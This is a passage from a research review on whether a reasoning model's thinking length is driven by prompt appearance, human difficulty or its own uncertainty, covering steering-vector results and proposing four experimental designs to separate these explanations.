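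The commitment and confidence vectors seem to act in different ways. When the researchers converted the vectors into the words they favour, the negative direction of the commitment vector gave words like "However" and "But". In Olmo, the two ends of the confidence vector gave words like "questionable" and "flawless". *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a similar contrast. A vector taken from a model before its reasoning training caused backtracking in the model after that training, although the vector didn't directly favour backtracking words. Vectors from later layers favoured those words but were less effective at causing backtracking.

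The effects on length appeared when Cheng and colleagues kept steering after a proposal in the middle of a trace. The averages across the three models were:

| Push | Change in response length | Change in number of further proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Towards high confidence | −1,323 tokens | −4.18 |
| Towards low confidence | +2,511 tokens | +4.75 |

A weaker push towards high confidence, applied from the first token, shortened responses by 8% in Qwen3-32B, 15% in Olmo and 20% in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, while average accuracy fell by only 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. Olmo's accuracy dropped more on a 2026 mathematics competition, from 80.8% to 75.8%. Starting the push after 5,000 tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy but lost about half or more of the reduction in length. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early confidence makes a model skip useful corrections at important steps.

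This is the best evidence so far for the disputed claim that a model's uncertainty affects how long it thinks, but the confidence vector has a problem similar to the difficulty vector's. High-rated and low-rated proposals come from different questions, and the high-rated ones probably come more often from questions that look easy, are easy for people or need fewer steps. Subject matter can't explain much of the effect, because the vectors from different question sets were very similar (cosine similarities of at least 0.85), but a general impression of easiness still could. Comparing high-rated and low-rated proposals for the same question would rule that out.

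The text of the trace also affects stopping. Adding a sentence that expressed confidence in the answer made the models more likely to end the trace within 128 tokens than steering that one token did. But a neutral sentence had 39% to 67% of the effect of the confident one, so the models seem to respond partly to the pattern of the text, regardless of the confidence it expresses.

### Does the model normally use the signal?

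Even if steering a signal changes how long a model thinks, natural changes in that signal may not explain why one trace is longer than another. For example, of the three models, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had the largest reduction in length when Cheng and colleagues steered from the first token. But in its unsteered traces, the strength of the confidence signal at a proposal had no correlation with whether the model then stopped. The correlations were 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen3-32B.

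In all three models, including the distilled one, a stronger confidence signal went with a lower probability of a backtracking word. Confidence may therefore affect whether the distilled model immediately starts another check, without determining when it stops thinking. Cheng and colleagues point out that the two models with a clear correlation were trained with reinforcement learning, whereas the distilled model learned from R1's traces. With only three models, that could be a coincidence.

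Low confidence doesn't always keep a model thinking. Some unsteered traces ended with the model remarking that it had already spent a lot of time and would go with its current answer. A model that stopped only when its confidence reached a fixed threshold wouldn't do this. One that weighed the expected gain from more thinking against the extra time could, but the remark could also be just a phrase learned from human writing.

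Length can also change when researchers steer something else. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), vectors meant to push arithmetic solutions towards correctness changed the length of the text and how often the model backtracked, but did not consistently improve the answers. More frequent steering mainly increased the number of correct answers that became wrong. A change in length is therefore weak evidence about what a vector represents, unless other vectors of the same size don't change length.

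*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that adding a steering vector just after the answer changed a model's confidence rating, but adding it one token later did not. This makes it unlikely that steering changed the rating just by disrupting the model in general, though the result concerns the rating and not the length of the reasoning trace. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, made separate vectors for backtracking and for expressing uncertainty in models distilled from R1. Each vector changed how often its own behaviour occurred on 50 new tasks. But a model can write "I'm not sure" more often without being less sure, so the vector for expressing uncertainty may only change the model's style.

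### Two vectors in the same model

None of these studies compares a confidence direction with a difficulty direction in one model. Sheng and colleagues steered only difficulty, and Cheng and colleagues compared confidence only with commitment. But both studies used R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and GPQA-Diamond, and in each, one setting shortened the output by about a fifth.

| Vector and push | Length without steering | Length with steering | Accuracy |
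|---|---|---|---|
| Towards "easier" (Sheng and colleagues) | 5,881 tokens | 4,696 tokens (−20%) | 55.8% → 44.7% |
| Towards "confident" (Cheng and colleagues) | 6,753 tokens | 5,471 tokens (−19%) | 60.5% → 59.2% |

For the same saving, accuracy fell 11 percentage points with the difficulty vector and about 1 with the confidence vector. If the two vectors carried the same signal, we would expect similar drops. The difference may arise because the confidence vector mostly removes repeated checks of a finished answer, while the difficulty vector also removes steps that the model needs.

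The two studies' procedures differed too much to support a firm conclusion. Sheng and colleagues added their vector at every layer, while Cheng and colleagues added theirs at a single layer, which may do less damage. The studies also set different limits on output length. Neither measured the angle between the two vectors, so the vectors could still overlap considerably.

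## Which experiments would separate the two explanations in a given model?

To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to change either the model's chance of error while keeping the prompt and the required work fixed, or how hard the prompt looks while keeping the chance of error fixed. Four experimental designs do this.

| Design | What changes | What stays the same | Access needed | Status |
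|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Crossed items | How hard the prompt looks and, separately, how often the model gets it right | Required work | API | Parts have precedents |
| 2. Two models | The model | The prompt | API | Proposal, with a partial precedent |
| 3. Teaching | What the model knows | The prompt | Fine-tuning | Proposal |
| 4. Steering | One signal in the activations | The prompt and the weights | Open weights | Parts have precedents |

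Designs 1 and 2 require only an API, the interface through which a company sells access to a model running on its own computers. The API must report the number of thinking tokens, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's do.

### Measuring length, success and required work

Researchers should compare thinking lengths as ratios by averaging their logarithms. With raw averages, a prompt whose traces grow from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens would count 50 times as much as one whose traces grow from 200 to 400, although both have doubled. Some models skip the trace on easy prompts, and since zero has no logarithm, researchers should analyze the share of attempts without a trace separately.

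A useful experiment measures the success rate with the normal trace and with thinking switched off. The rate without a trace approximates the model's chance of being right if it answered immediately. The difference between the two rates shows how much thinking helps. It also identifies hopeless prompts, on which a model that weighs the benefit of thinking against the extra compute would stop early, however unsure it was.

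If a model solves a prompt half the time, the standard error of its measured success rate is 22 percentage points with five attempts and 7 with 50. This noise makes human difficulty look more important than it is, as the earlier calculation with five attempts showed. Researchers should also measure success and length on different attempts, because otherwise a few long failures would affect both. This needn't double the number of attempts, since they can estimate success from attempts 1 to 25 and length from attempts 26 to 50, then swap the halves and average the two results.

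*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) comes close to this kind of analysis. The paper sorts questions into three equal groups by the model's success rate, then compares correct and incorrect attempts within each group. Correct attempts tended to be shorter on both easier and harder questions.

The paper leaves out attempts that hit the length limit. This prevents unfinished traces from counting as long failures, but it also removes the longest traces, which probably come mostly from the hardest questions. Suppose four of ten traces hit a limit of 32,000 tokens and the other six average 12,000. Leaving out the four gives a mean of 12,000, and counting them as 32,000 gives 20,000, which is still too low. The median of all ten avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how long the four would have become. If half or more of the traces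 hit the limit, the researcher should raise the limit or drop that prompt from every condition.

The amount of work a task requires is easiest to control when the number of steps is known. *Critical Thinking* (Lee, Rush and Vafa, 2025) describes ten such tasks as finite automata, machines that move from one state to another as they read each symbol. To decide whether 00110 contains an even number of ones, for example, the machine needs two states (even and odd) and five moves, one per digit. The researchers varied the numbers of moves and states separately and found the response length at which each model was most accurate. Across 11 models, this length had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of moves, but only 0.23 with the number of states.

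Lee and colleagues also found that tasks with similar accuracy had different best lengths. Prompts matched only by success rate could therefore still need very different amounts of text.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) measures required work as the shortest opening part of a trace after which the model can answer correctly. This accounts for stronger models needing fewer steps, but it also makes the measure depend on the model's competence. Holding it fixed would therefore remove some of the variation in uncertainty that the researcher wants to study. It works better as a check on prompts already matched by number of steps.

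The effort setting, sampling temperature and token limit should stay the same throughout. Effort made little difference in the GPT-OSS models that Hu and Wang tested, but it may matter more in others.

### Design 1: vary appearance and success separately

Some prompts in this design look harder than others, and both groups include prompts the model usually gets right and prompts it often gets wrong. A simple cipher can provide all four combinations while keeping the amount of decoding the same.

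| | Likely message (usually right) | Scrambled message (more often wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks easy** | "Move each letter 12 places back in the alphabet: etq xqrf tqd wqke mf tayq" | "Move each letter 12 places back in the alphabet: wqke tqd mf etq tayq xqrf" |
| **Looks hard** | "Cryptanalysis olympiad, final problem. The encryption maps the letter with index i to index i + 12 (mod 26). Recover the plaintext: etq xqrf tqd wqke mf tayq" | The same olympiad wording, followed by "wqke tqd mf etq tayq xqrf" |

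The messages decode to "she left her keys at home" and "keys her at she home left". Both contain the same six words, so decoding them letter by letter takes the same number of steps, and neither looks harder before it is decoded. A language model should make more mistakes on the scrambled message because its training favours likely text. A strong model may decode both every time, and the researcher would then need longer messages or rarer words to make the success rates differ.

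With about 100 sets of words, each in all four versions, the researcher can make every comparison within a single set. Varying the number of letters as well would show how much each extra step lengthens the trace.

There is a precedent for the part of this design that varies success. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicts that language models will be sensitive to how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, even on tasks with fixed rules. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The model decoded 92% of the most likely messages correctly but only 47% of the least likely, and it tended to use more tokens on the unlikely ones.

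An encrypted message gives little sign of whether its contents are likely, so surface features can't easily explain the longer traces. The model's own uncertainty could explain them, at least once the decoded words start to look wrong. The two messages in the table use the same words because unlikely text may also split into more tokens, which could itself lengthen the trace.

Another result from McCoy and colleagues shows why final success rates aren't enough. o1-preview was almost perfect at forming acronyms from the first letters of words (100%) and from their second letters (99.9%), but it used far more tokens on the second letters. Although the success rates are nearly equal, the extra length could still be related to the chance of error. Earlier models without reasoning training generally did much worse on the rarer versions of such tasks, so o1-preview might also have failed more often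 on the second letters if it had answered immediately. Its success rate without a trace would have settled that. It may also have used more tokens because it had to spell out each word to find the second letter.

The other part of the design needs wording that looks harder but leaves the task unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' rules for rewrites are a good starting point. The meaning, constraints, objective and answer format must stay the same, and the rewrite must not add an assumption or reveal any of the solution. Harder-looking wording is usually longer, so the researcher also needs a version that is wordy but plain, like the control rewrites in *TEMPER*.

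Published trick questions need to be chosen carefully. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents simple counting questions in the style of famous paradoxes. One imitates the birthday paradox but only asks how many rooms there are, and the answer is 1. Models typically first noted the resemblance, then tried to apply a complex solution. The best questions for this design would be those without added mathematical puzzles as distractors, but only 92 of the 812 qualify.

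*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes famous puzzles that people made trivial by changing a few words. It would be fairer to compare an edited puzzle with a plainly worded version of the same trivial question than with the original puzzle, because the edit removes most of the work. The writers were instructed to keep only edits that still misled large models, so most of these puzzles are prompts that look hard and that models get wrong.

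A simpler method is to describe the problem as hard. *Think How to Think* (2025) changed thinking length by starting traces with sentences such as "It seems difficult, let's think thoroughly." A cleaner test would use only "It seems difficult," because "let's think thoroughly" is an instruction.

*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) also set difficulty in advance, in a study of content moderation. People and models compared pairs of posts, and both took longer when the two posts were similarly offensive than when only one contained an offensive epithet. Both accounts predict this, since close comparisons are also uncertain. Moderation dilemmas are matters of judgement, so it is hard to define a success rate for them.

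Suppose a model's average thinking lengths on the cipher prompts are as follows:

| | Likely message | Scrambled message |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks easy** | 1,000 tokens | 1,200 tokens |
| **Looks hard** | 1,500 tokens | 1,800 tokens |

The olympiad wording lengthens traces by 50% and scrambling lengthens them by 20%, so both matter. But if the olympiad wording also made the model fail more often or lowered its confidence in its answers, some of the 50% could come from uncertainty. The researcher therefore has to check the success rate and confidence in all four cells.

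Riddles can separate surface features from human difficulty, which the cipher prompts don't do. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles by changing a few words. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the solver only has to count the days. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. People showed the opposite pattern, scoring 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions.

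The two versions of each riddle look almost identical, so their traces should be about equally long if surface features control length. The altered version should get the shorter trace if length depends on difficulty for humans, and the longer one if it depends on the model's chance of error. Fascendini and colleagues ran every model with thinking switched off, so this test would require repeating their experiment with it on and measuring the success rates again.

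Even then, a short trace on an altered riddle would be hard to interpret without also measuring the model's confidence. Models given the first 40% of each original riddle could reproduce up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word, so a model might give the memorised answer to an altered riddle with complete confidence and be wrong. The versions also differ somewhat in how much work they require, because finding a hidden meaning may take more steps than counting three days.

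### Design 2: give the same prompts to two models

Harder prompts get longer traces from nearly every model. *GIM* (2026), which introduces a set of test questions, reports that average token use rises roughly exponentially with a question's difficulty, regardless of the family of model or its thinking level. Comparing two models on the same prompt removes whatever the prompt adds to both models' traces. For prompt i,

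log(length in model A) = a_A + gᵢ + b × (A's failure rate) + noise

log(length in model B) = a_B + gᵢ + b × (B's failure rate) + noise

where a_A and a_B are the models' general wordiness, gᵢ is the effect of the prompt, and b is the effect of a model's own chance of failure. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

log(A's length ÷ B's length) = (a_A − a_B) + b × (A's failure rate − B's failure rate) + noise

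Dividing one model's trace length by another's on the same prompt removes the prompt's effect. For example, suppose models A and B both always solve one problem, on which A writes 3,000 tokens and B writes 2,000. On a second problem, A fails 80% of the time and B never fails, and A writes 6,000 tokens while B writes 2,500. A's traces are 1.5 times as long as B's on the first problem and 2.4 times as long on the second, so the ratio is 60% higher on the problem A often fails. A regression over several hundred prompts would show whether this pattern is general.

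The proposed experiment would run each prompt many times on both models. Wang's comparison of models on the same item is a partial precedent, but it used only one attempt per model.

The subtraction assumes that both models respond the same way to the prompt's features, including how much work it requires. Suppose a competition-style layout doubles the length of A's traces but doesn't change B's, and A also fails more often on competition problems. The regression would then wrongly attribute A's extra length to its failures.

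Recent models differ in how they respond to harder problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) grouped mathematics problems into four levels by how solvable they were. From the easiest level to the hardest, average output rose from 59,200 to 64,100 tokens in Kimi K2.6, but fell from 84,300 to 73,900 in Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26,800 to 19,900 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.6's output also fell among failed attempts alone, from 101,700 tokens to 73,900. The paper's simplest interpretation is that models give up on lines of reasoning sooner when problems are very hard. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, the puzzle size at which thinking length started to fall also differed between models.

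If one model stops thinking early on problems it can't solve, b could come out near zero or negative even though the model's uncertainty affects its thinking length. The researcher should therefore use only prompts on which thinking clearly improves both models' success rates, or on which the stronger model already succeeds without it. Factual questions are safer than mathematics, where a stronger model may use a shorter method. Two models from the same family are more likely to behave alike than two from different companies, and the ideal pair would be two copies of one model that differ only in their knowledge.

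### Design 3: teach the model some of the answers

Training can create such a pair. The researcher starts with several hundred factual questions that take one step of recall, such as who was mayor of a small town in 1911. The model should almost always get these questions wrong after a long trace, because if its traces are already short, learning the answers can't shorten them much.

A random half of the questions become the taught set, and the model trains on texts that state the facts they need. For each control question, it trains on the same number of texts about the town in that question, in a similar style and of similar length, but without the mayor's name. Both sets of texts go into one training run, so any general change in the model's habits affects both sets of questions. Suppose the results are:

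| Questions | Thinking length before | Thinking length after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 4,000 tokens | 2,600 tokens | 0.65 |
| Control | 4,000 tokens | 3,600 tokens | 0.90 |

The traces on taught questions shrank by 35%, but those on control questions shrank by 10% without any relevant teaching. The effect of teaching is

0.65 ÷ 0.90 = 0.72,

so teaching shortened the traces by about 28%. The questions themselves were the same before and after, and chance decided which ones were taught, so neither surface features nor human difficulty can explain the difference.

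Teaching rarely works on every question. If the success rate rose by 80 percentage points on the taught questions and did not change on the controls, the 28% reduction would understate the effect of going from always wrong to always right. If the logarithm of length changes in proportion to success, the full reduction would be about a third.

A small experiment could miss even an effect of this size. If the change in log length has a standard deviation of 0.5 across questions, a 28% reduction in length would be only about two standard errors from zero with 20 taught and 20 control questions, but more than six with 200 of each.

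Training the model on questions followed by short answers would spoil the test. If the training text were "Who was mayor of this town in 1911?" followed immediately by a name, the model would learn to answer that question without thinking, however unsure it was. Its traces on taught questions might fall from 4,000 tokens to 50, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the drop to knowledge. Training the model on short questions and answers about the control towns too wouldn't solve this, because all the traces might then fall to 50 tokens and hide any real effect.

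The training texts should therefore be ordinary statements that never contain the test question. They should state the fact in several ways, including in the direction the question requires. Fascendini and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that learned "A is B" often failed to learn "B is A".

Teaching also makes the subject of a question more familiar to the model. In the maze experiment by Palod and colleagues, trace length matched the required work only on mazes close to the training data, so familiarity alone might change thinking length. The control texts therefore have to mention their towns as often as the taught texts do.

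A stronger check would add a third set of questions, for which the model is taught false answers, such as a wrong name for the mayor. These questions would be as familiar as the ones with true taught answers, and the model should become confident in its answers even though they are wrong. If its traces shortened as much as they did for true facts, thinking length would depend on the model's confidence, or simply on having an answer available, rather than on whether the answer was right. If only the true facts shortened the traces, the model might be detecting a conflict between the false facts and others it has learned.

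No shortening on the taught questions, despite a large rise in success, would be strong evidence against the own-uncertainty account for factual recall.

Researchers can run this experiment through an API only if the provider lets customers fine-tune a reasoning model on ordinary text. Otherwise they need an open-weight model.

### Design 4: steer difficulty and success separately

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained separate probes for human difficulty and the model's own success on the same problems, but did not change the activations. Sheng and colleagues did change them, but only along a vector based on human difficulty. A proposed experiment would combine the two approaches in one model.

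The researcher first needs a direction in the model's activations for each quantity. To find one for the model's own success, they could subtract the average activations on problems it usually fails from those on problems it usually solves, after matching the two groups for human difficulty and number of steps. For human difficulty, they would compare problems people find hard with problems people find easy, matched for the model's success and number of steps. Matching matters because the signals along two directions can rise and fall together across problems even when the directions are at right angles.

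The two directions will probably still overlap. If s and d are vectors of length 1 for success and difficulty, and s · d is their cosine similarity, then

success direction without the overlap = s − (s · d) d

If the cosine similarity is 0.6, the vector left after removing the overlap has a length of √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8, so the researcher has to scale it back up to 1 to make the pushes equal in size. They should remove the overlap from d in the same way, or they would attribute any effect of the shared part to human difficulty. The shared part needs its own test, because if it alone affects thinking length, pushing along either cleaned direction won't change that length.

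The researcher then changes the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes the first token of its trace. Adding a vector is one way to do this. Another is to swap the value of one signal between problems A and B:

new activation for A = old activation for A + [(activation for B − activation for A) · s] s

The swap gives problem A the success signal of problem B and leaves everything orthogonal to s unchanged. It also keeps the signal within its normal range, whereas a strong push may damage the model, as seems to have happened when Sheng and colleagues' models scored below chance.

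Adding random vectors of the same size as the success direction shows how much any disturbance changes thinking length. Kumaran and colleagues scaled their vectors to 3% of the typical size of the activations at each layer, and the random vectors could be scaled the same way. Testing 100 of them would show whether the success direction's effect is unusually large. Some should be differences between the average activations on two random groups of prompts, because a completely random vector may point in a direction that the model hardly uses.

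Confidence needs to be measured in the same runs, for example by having the model rate its chance of success before it starts the trace. If the success direction changes length but not confidence, it probably affects length through something other than confidence. If it changes confidence but not length, the model may not use its confidence to decide how long to think. Cause and effect are clearer here than in the mediation analysis of abstention, because that analysis included the choice to abstain in its definition of confidence.

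A comparison between the two directions may favour human difficulty, because Lugoloobi and colleagues found that linear probes predict it from the activations more accurately than they predict the model's own success. Pushing the activations along a poorly estimated success direction would have a weak effect even if the underlying signal were important. Part of that signal may not lie along any single direction, since a small neural network predicted GPT-OSS-20B's correct answers at high effort better than their linear probe did (AUROC 0.76 against 0.64, averaged over three mathematics sets). A null result for the success direction is therefore weak evidence that the signal is unimportant, unless the push clearly changed the model's confidence.

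Steering before the first token tests only what the model does at the start. The researcher could also apply both directions at later decision points, with Cheng and colleagues' experiments on proposed answers as a precedent.

### What each pattern of results would mean

| What controls thinking length | Design 1: crossed items | Design 2: two models | Design 3: teaching | Design 4: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
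| Prompt features | Longer when the prompt looks harder, whatever the success rate | Difference in length unrelated to difference in success | Taught and control traces change equally | Only the difficulty direction changes length |
| The model's own uncertainty | Longer when the model often fails, whatever the wording | Relatively longer in the model that fails more | Taught traces shorten more than control traces | The success direction changes confidence and length |
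| Both | Both have an effect | Relatively longer in the model that fails more | Taught traces shorten more, but differences due to wording remain | Both directions change length |
| Required work | Neither has an effect, but longer messages get longer traces | Difference in length unrelated to difference in success | Taught and control traces change equally | Neither direction changes length |
| Confidence that the model computes from surface features | Length and initial confidence follow the wording, whatever the success rate | Difference in length unrelated to difference in success | Success rises on taught questions, but initial confidence and length change no more than on controls | The success direction changes confidence and length |

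The predictions for the two models hold only if both respond to prompt features in the same way, and the predictions for uncertainty hold only on prompts where more thinking could help. The row for required work is mostly null results, which are convincing only if the experiments were large enough to detect a modest effect.

The model in the last row would look uncertainty-driven to a researcher who used only steering. Teaching it the answer would reveal the difference, but only if the researcher measures its confidence before it recalls an answer. Once the model has learned the mayor's name, it will assign the name a high probability when forced to answer, even if it never used that information to decide how long to think.

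The designs may also disagree because different factors control different parts of the trace. Olympiad wording might make a model write more before its first candidate answer, while a strange decoded message makes it write more afterwards. In an open-weight model, the researcher can measure the two parts separately, as Rodionov and colleagues did with irrelevant text. An API that hides the raw trace gives only the total length, so the two effects would look as if both factors controlled a single decision.
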